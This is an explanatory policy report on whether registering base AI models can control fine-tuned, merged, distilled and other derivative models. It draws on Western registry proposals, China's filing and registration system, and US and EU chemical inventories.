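# Can mandatory registration of base AI models control what is built on them?

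## What is base model registration, and how is it meant to reach what is built on the model?

A base model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that other people can adapt it. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama models. In laws, such models are also called "foundation models" or "general-purpose AI models". Base model registration is a legal duty to enter such a model on an official list before anyone supplies or uses it. China included a version of this duty in a 2024 rule, and a group of mostly North American writers has proposed another.

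Registering base models is attractive because only a handful of companies can train the largest ones, while a great many people build on them. If registering the base models were enough to govern the products, a government could do it with a small office. Whether it is enough depends on what happens between the base model and the product, which varies a good deal.

### How people build on a base model

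A model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights, usually on a model hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and then run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

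Suppose a company trains a base model called Heron, sells API access to it and publishes its weights. Five products are then built on it.

1. A bank runs a customer-service chatbot that calls Heron through the API. The bank writes the instructions and the web page, and changes nothing in the model.
2. A medical software company downloads Heron and fine-tunes it to write discharge summaries. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, here hospital records, and it changes the weights. The company now has a model file of its own, which it sells to hospitals.
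3. A games studio trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that makes Heron talk like a pirate when a player loads the two together. The studio distributes only the adapter.
4. A hobbyist merges Heron with another firm's model by combining the two sets of weights into one. The hobbyist then quantises the result, which means storing the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on a laptop, and uploads it under a new name.
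5. A start-up distils Heron. It sends a large number of questions through the API, collects the answers and trains a small model on them. The small model contains none of Heron's weights.

A derivative is any model made from a base model by steps like these. The bank's chatbot is therefore a product built on Heron but not a derivative of it. The other four involve derivatives, if Heron with the pirate adapter loaded counts as a separate model.

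Model hubs already keep a rough record of such relations. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field in which an uploader can name one or more base models, and the site then infers whether the upload is an adapter, a merge, a quantised version or a fine-tune. None of these labels covers distillation, so the start-up would have to list its model as one of the four or, more likely, leave the field blank.

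There are many models to track, and their lineages are complicated. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 120,000 and worried that even a small fraction of them could overwhelm a registry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million. The family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents vary widely in size and shape, and documentation tends to become shorter and more formulaic from parent to descendant. Derivatives are also widely used. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with continued pretraining (further training of the general kind that made the base model) for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. In a separate breakdown, 7% of downloads are of models that have been through two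 or more rounds of derivation, which a rule covering only the first generation would miss.

### Registration, licensing and approval

People use these three words loosely, but the differences between them determine how much power a register confers. Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists based largely at Stanford, describe registration as a duty to give the government specified information, generally before starting an activity, and to keep it up to date. For example, someone who agrees to act in the United States for a foreign government must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and can be fined or imprisoned for wilfully failing to do so.

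Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until an authority has reviewed them and given permission. Approval, as the word is used here, applies the same control to a single product. For example, before a company may sell a vaccine in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the studies and sometimes inspects the factory. If the authority does nothing, the product stays off the market under licensing or approval, but goes on sale under a rule that only requires registration.

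Official names don't reliably show which system is in force. American law speaks of pesticide "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency decides each case after weighing the costs and benefits of the pesticide's use, so Guha and colleagues treat it as licensing. The rules for medical devices combine registration and licensing. Every manufacturer registers and lists its devices, but only the riskier ones need clearance before sale.

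In 2026, American policymakers proposed or adopted AI measures both stronger and weaker than mandatory registration. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that senators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. No text was public at that point, but a power to block release would go well beyond keeping a list of models. An executive order of June 2026 was weaker, setting up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, the order rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes another approach in California, New York and Illinois, where state laws are built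 around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Registration is mandatory, unlike the June order, but in its pure form it does not let officials reject a model on its merits. Its advocates chose it partly for that reason. Licensing would require a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before sale. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the Guha article, estimates that these would take months, if not years, to set up. It adds that registration shares many of licensing's problems, which registration's advocates say less about.

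### The registry proposal

The main proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023), argued that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They proposed that each country create a registry for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Developers would have to describe, in confidence, a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The company would keep the weights and the training data.

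The proposal would enforce registration in two ways. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model covered by the rule, or for any company, government body or individual to use one. A developer who filed inadequate or deceptive information could also lose its registration. The proposal included no other substantive requirements at that stage. Its authors contrasted it with the draft of the EU's AI Act then under discussion, which would have put details of foundation models in a public database and attached other obligations. They expected licensing to follow for some uses, such as models that help run a power grid, and called registration a foundation for it.

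McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the commentary into a design. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated. A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A model would qualify by crossing any one of these thresholds:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of computation in training;
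- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or a fragment of one;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs, parameters being another name for weights;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on data about fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model has been shown to make work in those fields easier.

The proposal sets its thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Each entry would cover the developer's legal identity, the model's size, computation and general architecture, the amount and type of data, the hardware, security measures, the results of any tests the developer had run, how the developer monitors the model after release, and whether the weights are open. The proposal rules out mandatory standards and licensing on the grounds that nobody yet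 knew enough about testing AI models to enforce standards with confidence. It also explains how several versions of a model could share one entry as a "family".

The public could look up whether a model is registered, but only approved officials could see the rest.

The theory behind registration comes from Hadfield (2026), *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a paper for the journal PNAS. Hadfield borrows the term "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who used it to describe how states make their territory and people readable to officials through land maps, fixed surnames and birth records. Modern states do the same for companies, cars and securities. Hadfield argues that they have not yet done so for advanced AI models because private firms build them behind trade secrecy and outsiders cannot predict what such general tools will do. The threshold for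 registration should therefore be set where the state no longer knows enough about models, which may not be where they become dangerous. Registering a model does not mean that the state has found it dangerous or safe.

### Buyer verification and the off-switch

Under the proposal, registration would reach products through buyer verification, a duty on commercial users of a base model to check that it is registered. Hadfield compares this to the duties of employers, who face penalties if they fail to check that a new recruit may legally work in the country, and of banks, which must check that a business opening an account legally exists. The state would need fewer inspectors because corporate customers would do some of the checking. Foreign developers, whom a national regulator might struggle to fine, would also have a reason to comply, because without registration they would lose their customers.

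McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, and secondarily by fining developers. Each registered model would get a unique identifier and an entry in a searchable public database. Developers would receive digital certificates to show customers, similar to those that put a padlock next to a website's address. Businesses that skipped the check would pay fines scaled to their size and how much they used the model. McKernon and colleagues expect the requirement to work best between businesses and see little point in prosecuting ordinary people who use a chatbot. They say less about whether a business could carry out the check in practice.

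Hadfield's off-switch relies on buyers verifying that a model is registered. If one developer discloses a dangerous capability that its competitors have not tested for, officials can look through the other entries, find a model likely to have the same capability and suspend its registration. Customers who check the register will then see that the model is suspended, and any who keep using it will be breaking the law. For this to work quickly, the check has to be continuous, and Hadfield suggests that it might happen at each call to an API. The term "off-switch" is slightly misleading, since the registry has no connection to the machines that run the model and relies on legal liability to make people stop using it.

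If officials suspend Heron's entry in the register, its developer, which wants to obey the law, can close the API, which would stop the bank's chatbot. The medical software company's fine-tuned copy doesn't use the API. It runs on hospital computers and will keep running until the company or a hospital stops it. The pirate game's players also have their own copies of Heron. The hobbyist's merged model has a different name and a second parent model that may be properly registered. The start-up's model needed Heron only during training, so it can now run without it.

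Open-weight models are a difficulty for registration. McKernon and colleagues write that open models cannot be controlled after deployment, because there is no longer a single point at which access can be denied, and conclude that scrutiny has to come before release. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own internal processes should have to check the register. Hadfield says this depends on the risks such models pose, and that the matter was not pressing because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That reason no longer holds once an open-weight model crosses the threshold.

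The proposal's first aim is visibility, so none of this refutes it on its own terms. As Hadfield puts it, "you can't regulate what you can't see". Guha and colleagues, again including Cuéllar, likewise judge that registration, taken alone, is best at closing gaps in what regulators know. It also supplies the names and identifiers an agency needs to tell whether two reports of harm concern the same model. The 2023 commentary and its successors only partly support the larger claim that registration can control derivatives. That support comes from the buyer's duty and the power to suspend, both of which concern the registered model itself.

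### Why chemical inventories are a useful comparison

The chemical industry has long been regulated from a list of inputs. A chemical inventory is an official list of the substances that may be made or sold in a country, and authorities use it to tell existing substances from new ones. The United States keeps one under its Toxic Substances Control Act. The European Union goes further with REACH, a regulation that McKernon and colleagues cite among their precedents. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide data on its identity, uses and hazards. Substances of high concern need a separate authorisation. Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, highlights the regulation's governing principle, "no data no market", and suggests something similar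 for AI. That thought experiment would have registered particular applications, such as facial recognition. The proposals since 2023 are closer to a chemical inventory because they would register the base model, which is further up the supply chain.

The main similarity is that both lists cover basic inputs used in many products. One solvent goes into paint, glue and nail varnish, and no regulator wants a separate file on every tin. Chemical law has therefore had to settle when an altered substance counts as a new one, how to treat mixtures, and whether a restriction on an ingredient also applies to the finished article. Fine-tuned models, merges and chatbots raise similar questions. The comparison has limits. A chemist can often find a solvent in a sample of paint, but the methods for finding Heron in the hobbyist's merge are much less settled. Anyone with a copy of a model can also make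 unlimited further copies, which a buyer of paint cannot do with the solvent.

### Four conditions for reaching a derivative

For registration of a base model to control a derivative, four things must be true of that derivative.

1. **The base model must be on the register.** Thresholds make this less certain than it sounds. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations at the start needs between a sixth and an eighth as much two years later, and drops below the computation threshold with its abilities intact. The authors accept that the numbers will need constant revision. Developers may also simply not comply. Guha and colleagues point to the federal registry of clinical trials, where a study found almost 55% of sampled trials in breach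 of reporting rules and officials had shied away from punishing anyone.

2. **The derivative must be recognisable as a descendant of the base model.** Officials who suspend Heron's entry need some way to find out what came from it. The medical software company may say so on its website. The hobbyist might name one parent and forget the other, and the start-up has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

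3. **A duty must attach to the derivative.** Knowing that a model descends from Heron changes nothing unless the law says what follows. Under the 2024 design a business need not check a model that falls outside the registration criteria, and a small distilled model could easily fall outside them. Size is a doubtful test here anyway. Guha and colleagues note that fine-tuning, or connecting a model to other software, can add substantially to its abilities after release, so regulators may clear a model and discover later that a modified version would have met the threshold.

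4. **Someone must be able to refuse the derivative.** A rule needs a person or company in a position to say no: a developer who can close an account, a hub that can take down a file, a hospital that can decline to buy. For the bank's chatbot there is an obvious candidate. For a merged model already sitting on ten thousand laptops there may be none.

Registration can reach a product only if all four conditions are met. The bank's chatbot, which contains no modified model, comes closest to meeting the equivalent of all four. The start-up's distilled model could fail the last three even if Heron's own entry were complete and accurate.

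## What happened when China required services to use registered base models?

In February 2024, Chinese standards officials told companies that a public AI service built on another firm's base model had to use a model already on file with the authorities. This is the closest thing to a real trial of whether a register of base models can control what people build on them. The trial was short, as the officials left the requirement out of a draft national standard that May, and the final standard, in force since November 2025, doesn't contain it either. China still keeps lists of models and applications, with 2,200 entries in total, but it now regulates derivatives mainly by requiring each provider to submit its own product.

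### The 2024 clause

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other departments in July 2023. Under the measures, a company must assess the safety of any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and file the service with the CAC. The measures leave most of the detail open, but a standards committee, TC260, filled in some of it with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024).

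Most of the document concerns what a model may produce. It lists 31 risks, from copyright infringement to forbidden political content, and sets out how providers should test for them. A single sentence, in the part on model safety, requires a provider building a service on a third party's foundation model to use one that the regulator has on file. The document also defines "foundation model" in much the usual way. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, which all had base models of their own to sell, helped draft the document.

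If Heron, the base model from the previous section, had not been registered, a Chinese bank could not have offered the public a chatbot built on it, however carefully the bank had tested the chatbot.

China's requirement resembles Hadfield's buyer verification, with two differences. It applied only to companies serving the public. Chinese officials also review a model before they accept the filing, so their list contains models they have approved, not just models developers have described to them.

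Peng Zhang, who writes the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, noted in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* that the document containing the clause was not legally enforceable and was not a national standard. Zhang nevertheless expected companies to follow it. It was the only official text that spelled out the safety assessment, and regulators used it to judge services. Zhang read the clause as exempting research and development, but wrote that enforcing it would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then building on the open-weight Llama 2. None of the enforcement reports discussed below mentions the clause.

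### Why the clause disappeared

TC260 published a draft national standard in May 2024 to succeed the technical document. The draft kept most of the document's content but dropped the sentence on base models. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) called this the most significant change in the draft and a clear shift in policy. Companies could now fine-tune a foreign open-weight model such as Llama 3 and offer the result to the public. Zhang attributed the change to regulators giving way after Chinese AI companies and many experts questioned the restriction.

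The evidence for this explanation is thin. Zhang names no company or expert who objected and cites no official statement of reasons. Zhang quotes the committee as saying that the earlier document had achieved "a good consensus" among regulators and companies, which doesn't suggest a dispute. The explanation is still plausible, because the clause threatened a common way of doing business and the change removed exactly that threat. Alternatively, a separate check on the base model may have seemed to add little, because providers had to file their own services anyway.

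A draft has no force, so the clause presumably remained formally in place until the successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the new standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its chapter on model safety covers training, output, monitoring, updates and separating the computers used for training from those that run the service. The standard contains no rule about whose base model a provider may use, and it omits the earlier definition of "foundation model".

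Under one remaining provision on foundation models, a provider with an interactive service "should" tell the public which model it uses, but the assessment guide at the back treats this as optional. Providers must still give users a summary of the models and algorithms behind the service.

The final standard relies mainly on testing the product. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of the 31 risks. Under the accompanying test method, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The provider must also have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after an important update. These tests are the same whether the base model is Chinese or foreign, filed or unfiled. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates, but in practice companies seeking approval are measured against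 it.

### The two tracks

With the clause gone, a base model's filing status now helps determine which of two procedures a product must go through. Filing (*beian*) is the full review of a generative AI service. Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for a product that calls a model already on file. "Registration" in the Chinese system is therefore narrower than in the rest of this report.

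Guangzhou Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to the procedures, describes filing in roughly these steps:

1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and receives a form.
2. It prepares a safety assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, a user agreement and a privacy policy.
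3. It tests the model itself and sets up accounts for the officials. One account has the company's extra moderation filters switched on and another has them off, so officials can see what the model does without help.
4. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The national regulator carries out its own review and, if the model passes, issues a filing number.

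In the terms of the previous section this is approval, whatever its name.

Registration covers an application or function that directly calls a filed model, through an API or by other means. The local office handles registration, and the company needs no safety assessment report. The company then receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

How much lighter registration is in practice seems to depend on the province. The Guangzhou guide lists otherwise similar paperwork for the two tracks and describes official testing for both. Sabio (2026) writes in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that China has no uniform national checklist and that companies should allow several weeks to several months. Sabio's firm, AppInChina, sells help with registration, so it has some interest in making the process sound hard.

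The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on the lists, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires providers on both tracks to display which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and number. They must show this prominently in the product or on its details page, so a customer of the bank could learn that the chatbot runs on Heron. The duty covers only one step of the lineage. If Heron were itself a fine-tuned version of another model, the notice would not require the bank to mention that.

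The lists are also hard to use for checking a supplier. The regulator releases them in batches as Word documents, with no searchable database. Sabio warns that the name on file may differ from the brand name, and that one developer may have filed several models or versions separately. It advises buyers to get written confirmation that the exact version they are paying for is on file. Hadfield's automatic check at each API call would need a much better system for looking up models.

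### Fine-tuned and self-hosted models

The boundary between the tracks rests on the word "directly", which neither the regulator's notice nor the Guangzhou guide defines. Sabio gives the most detailed reading. A company can write its own instructions for a filed model, design its own interface and arrange its own workflow, and still use registration. Full filing becomes the more likely route if the company:

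- fine-tunes the model, or trains an adapter for it;
- merges or distils models;
- runs an open-weight model on its own machines for public use;
- uses a foreign model that nobody has filed in China.

A product that looks up documents and passes them to an unchanged model falls somewhere in between, and Sabio suggests asking the local office first.

Sabio cites no rule for this boundary, so it is best treated as a practitioner's interpretation. It fits the official wording well enough for fine-tuning, since a company running its own altered copy of Heron is not calling the model that officials reviewed. The fit is less clear for a company running an unaltered copy on its own servers, because the phrase "by other means" could be stretched to cover that.

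The Mercedes-Benz voice assistant shows that a product can need its own filing even when a large Chinese company supplies the model. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the assistant uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Chinese arm, Douyin. It handles conversation, navigation and cabin controls in the electric CLA, and the city expected it to serve 70,000 vehicles a year by 2026. The Mercedes-Benz sales company in China nonetheless put the assistant through national review as a separate large model. The announcement doesn't explain why registration was not enough. Fine-tuning is an obvious guess, but Mercedes-Benz may have had another reason. By contrast, the registered applications that Sabio lists include a customer-service assistant from the ride-hailing company Didi and a dictionary from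 NetEase.

Some institutions still track whether a base model is on file. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for campus AI projects, asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model to name the base model and state whether it is Chinese or foreign. It also asks whether the base model is on file and, if so, for the filer, date and number of the filing. The form has a box for "no" and doesn't indicate that ticking it would end the project.

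A base model's filing therefore does little for the models derived from it. On Sabio's reading, a company that changes the weights must go through a full review again. A company that leaves a filed model unchanged avoids the safety report and the national review, so the present system encourages companies to build on filed base models, whereas the 2024 clause prohibited unfiled ones.

### How fast the lists have grown

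By 31 October 2026 the regulator had accepted 1,245 services for filing, about twice as many as a year earlier, and local offices had registered 955 applications, about three times as many. The earlier figures were 611 and 306, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025).

Registrations now make up most of the new entries. The batch announced in November 2025 had 73 filings and 35 registrations, compared with 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October 2026. More companies may be choosing to build on filed models without changing them, as we would expect from the incentive. Local offices may also have become quicker, or the 2026 enforcement campaign may have frightened companies that had been ignoring the rules into registering. We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations is right. We also don't know what share of eligible products is on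 the lists, because nobody has published an estimate of the number of eligible products.

These lists are easy to confuse with China's separate register of algorithms, which first covered recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a user, and later took in generative AI as well. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. A generative AI service may need both an entry in this register and a model filing. Some local governments pay companies to complete the process, and Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so companies don't always register out of fear of the regulator.

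### What gives the Chinese register its power

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with a British one that is also called a register. Since February 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish a description of each algorithmic tool that interacts with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Departments write the entries themselves and no regulator checks them. A department that publishes nothing may still use the tool. The register had about eighty entries by 2025.

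In a 2022 British entry, two police forces described a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse and promised an impact assessment before they used it. By 2025 they had neither published the assessment nor updated the entry. The tool was on hold, but Pi and colleagues could learn this only from other sources.

The British register shows the public far more than the Chinese lists do. A British entry may give a tool's data sources, its performance and the risks its owners have identified. The Chinese lists show little beyond names, purposes and numbers, while the regulator keeps the technical material. China's system gets its force from the rules around the lists. Companies must report changes within ten working days, officials review models before launch, and a company that skips the process can face removal from app stores, fines or, in extreme cases, prosecution. Pi and colleagues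 conclude that effective oversight depends on mandatory registration, verification and consequences.

It is unclear how well Chinese officials check what companies claim. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not watch officials review a submission or tell whether they have the staff and skill to do it properly. They also caution against reading too much into the lack of British penalties, since the British register covers government bodies and the Chinese one covers mostly companies. The comparison supports the view that China can keep a service off the market, but it is much weaker evidence that the review catches dangerous models.

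### Enforcement

China has run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI, and both covered failures to file as well as content offences. The first began in April 2025. By June, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). Unfiled products were a main target of the campaign's first phase. The Shanghai office penalised three applications for serving the public without completing the filing process, and the Zhejiang office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not been through a safety assessment. The second phase targeted rumours and vulgar content, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

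These local cases are the clearest evidence that officials punish a missing filing as an offense in itself, but there are very few of them compared with the 3,500 products. It is unknown how many of the other products were unfiled and how many were on file but used for fraud or pornography.

The second campaign was much larger. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes four months of planned action, mostly against disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content, with checks on whether large models had completed registration. First-phase results published in July 2026 show that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, removed over 6 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 26,000 accounts. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists the targets of that phase as failure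 to file or register, weak moderation, the poisoning of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, but the published totals aren't broken down by target.

Comparing the 14,000 products with the 2,200 entries on the lists doesn't show that most Chinese AI services are unregistered, because a product on file can still break the content rules, and some of the websites may not have needed to file. The campaigns do show that officials can remove products in large numbers. They also led at least one large company, Huawei, to add a review of filing status to its app store.

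### What falls outside the system

The most important limit is that the measures cover only services to the public. The draft of April 2023 had applied to those who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public. Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the two texts, shows that the final version dropped "develop" and expressly exempted companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore fine-tune any model for its own staff. The firm's client bulletin, *汉坤专递* (2026), still describes research and internal use as outside the measures.

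It is less clear which services count as serving "the public." In a commentary on the final text, Han Kun Law Offices (2023) warned that suppliers selling to businesses are not automatically exempt. If those businesses use the model to serve the public at large, as with a customer-service bot, the supplier may well count as serving the public too. A test version with enough users may also count, as may a product that simply wraps another company's model. A foreign company serving people in mainland China has the same duties as a local one.

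The rules also cover models that run on the user's own device. In July 2026 the regulator announced that seven AI services running on phones had completed filing, including those of Apple, Samsung and Huawei. Under the section of GB/T 45654-2025 on such services, the provider must activate the model through official channels on first use, send security updates when the phone is online, keep safety logs and have a way to update the model itself. These measures partly address the problem of copies that can't be shut off through an API, because the phone maker still has a connection to the phone.

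Publishing weights is the largest gap. The 2024 technical document and the final standard both define a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, a programmable interface "etc." Someone who uploads weights for others to download offers neither interface, though "etc." could be read to cover them. Han Kun's account of the measures doesn't mention publication. The most natural reading is that the duty begins when somebody uses the weights to run a public service. Other laws may apply sooner. The same 2026 bulletin warns that supplying weights trained in China to a foreign company can count as exporting technology, which needs a licence if the technology is on the restricted list. That warning is about dealings with particular companies, and it is unclear how it would apply to a free download.

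If Heron were on file in China and all five products built on it were offered there, the rules would probably treat them as follows. The entries for modified models rely on Sabio's reading.

| Product | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The bank's chatbot, which calls Heron through the API | Registration with the local office |
| The medical company's fine-tuned model, sold to hospitals | Possibly exempt if only hospital staff use it; full filing if patients do |
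| The games studio's pirate adapter | No clear duty for distributing the file; full filing if the studio runs the adapted model as an online service |
| The hobbyist's merged model, uploaded to a hub | No clear duty for the upload; full filing for anyone who builds a public service on it |
| The start-up's distilled model | Full filing before it serves the public |

The hobbyist's upload would be the hardest of these for Chinese officials to control. The 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets, so officials have shown some willingness to act against files as well as services, but the published results mention no open-weight models.

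## How did chemical inventories separate new substances from old ones?

The United States and the European Union both began by setting a cutoff date. Substances already sold by then went on an official list and stayed on the market. Anyone who wanted to make a substance that wasn't on the list had to tell the authorities first. This let the laws start quickly, but for decades officials examined new substances and mostly left alone the existing ones, which made up most of the trade. The EU abolished the distinction in 2007. The United States still has it, although Congress made the review of new substances much stricter in 2016.

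Regulators would face the same choice on the first day of a base model register, because companies already build on many unregistered models.

### The first American list

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. The Act covers most industrial chemicals and leaves pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics and a few other categories to separate laws. It ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compile the TSCA Inventory, a list of every substance that companies made, processed or imported in the United States for uses the Act covers. According to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*, companies had from January to May 1978 to report substances that had been in commerce since January 1975. The agency published a first version in 1979 and a second, with about 62,000 substances, in 1982.

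The law treats a substance as "existing" if it is on the Inventory and "new" if it is not, however long chemists have known about it. Nobody had to show that the first 62,000 substances listed were safe. The EPA could restrict one of them later, but only if it found an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome rule that would deal with it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of an EPA ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

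The EPA examined few old substances closely. *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that by 1994 the agency had reviewed about 2% of the original 62,000 and had issued rules to control nine chemicals in almost 18 years. According to the GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the EPA had ordered companies to test fewer than 200. At that point, three-quarters of the substances on the Inventory still dated from before reviews of new substances began.

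The TSCA Inventory contained 86,862 substances at the latest count, in July 2025, and 42,578 of them were "active", according to EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*. The label comes from a review of the list that Congress ordered in 2016. In 2017 and 2018, companies told the EPA which substances they had made, imported or processed during the ten years to June 2016, and the agency received more than 90,000 responses. Before then, the Inventory didn't show which substances were still in use.

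The public can search the Inventory, but the public version gives only generic names for substances whose exact identity is a trade secret. A company that can't find its substance there still can't be sure the substance is new. It can ask the EPA to search the full master file if it shows a genuine intention to make or import the substance. Without that condition, competitors could use these requests to find out each other's secrets.

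### From notice to permission

Anyone who plans to make or import a new substance must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. According to the EPA, the notice covers the substance's structure, production process, expected volume, intended uses, likely releases and human exposure. It must include any test results the company has, but the company doesn't have to run tests to file.

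Until 2016, a company could start production if the EPA did not act within the 90 days, so the system was closer to registration than to approval.

The 2016 Lautenberg Act amendments reversed that default. The EPA must now reach a decision on every notice, and its *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out the possible outcomes. If the agency finds that a substance is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may begin at once. If it finds that the substance does pose an unreasonable risk, it must act to protect against that risk. It must issue an order limiting or prohibiting the substance if the information is insufficient to judge the risk, if there may be an unreasonable risk, or if large quantities are likely to reach people or the environment. If the EPA misses the deadline, it refunds the fee, but the company still has to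 wait.

The industry now complains mainly about delays. The American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical makers, counted 446 new substances under review in January 2026, 409 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. The Council wants faster reviews and chose its figures to support that, but they still show how long companies can wait for approval when an agency can't keep up.

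In 2016, forty years after the Act, Congress also changed the rules for old substances. The EPA must now work through them in order of priority, judge their risks without weighing costs, and restrict those it finds too risky. It no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome rule. These changes weakened the protection from regulation that the first list had given old substances.

Within 30 days of first making a new substance, a company sends the EPA a notice of commencement, and the agency adds the substance to the Inventory. The EPA receives about 400 of these notices a year. Once listed, the substance is "existing" for every company, so a competitor can make it without filing a premanufacture notice.

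### The low-volume exemption

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new substance a year can apply for a lighter procedure. The notice period is then 30 days instead of 90, according to EPA's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* (2023). Other exemptions cover substances with low releases and exposure, test marketing, research, and some polymers.

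EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) tightened the exemption in December 2024. A company now needs the EPA's approval before it starts production, and PFAS no longer qualify for the exemption. PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a large family of fluorine-based chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Even a few tonnes a year can matter a good deal, so volume was a poor guide to their risk.

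Exempt substances never go on the Inventory, so they remain new for any other company, which has to file its own notice or apply for its own exemption.

Under McKernon and colleagues' registry design, a developer whose model falls below the computing thresholds files nothing, whereas a company producing less than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical still has to describe it to officials, who can turn it down.

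### Europe's two lists

The European Community classed substances as "existing" if they were on its market between January 1971 and 18 September 1981. It recorded them in the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS), a closed list of about 100,000 entries. For any other substance, a company had to notify a national authority and supply test results. Notified substances went on a second list, the European List of Notified Chemical Substances (ELINCS), which grew to a few thousand entries. Unlike in the United States, notification did not make a substance "existing", so the next company to make it had to notify as well.

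The rules were much stricter for new substances than for old ones. Duties for a new substance began at 10 kilograms a year, while a company could sell thousands of tonnes of an old one without testing it. In a 2001 policy paper, the European Commission estimated that old substances made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. A 1993 regulation had provided for official risk assessments of the most worrying old substances, but the authorities selected only 141.

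REACH replaced this system in June 2007. It requires registration of both old and new substances from one tonne a year. It also moved the work of gathering data from governments to manufacturers and importers, whose role SCI's *EU REACH regulation* describes. Registration is still not approval, because the European Chemicals Agency checks that a file is complete before accepting it but doesn't judge whether the substance should be on sale.

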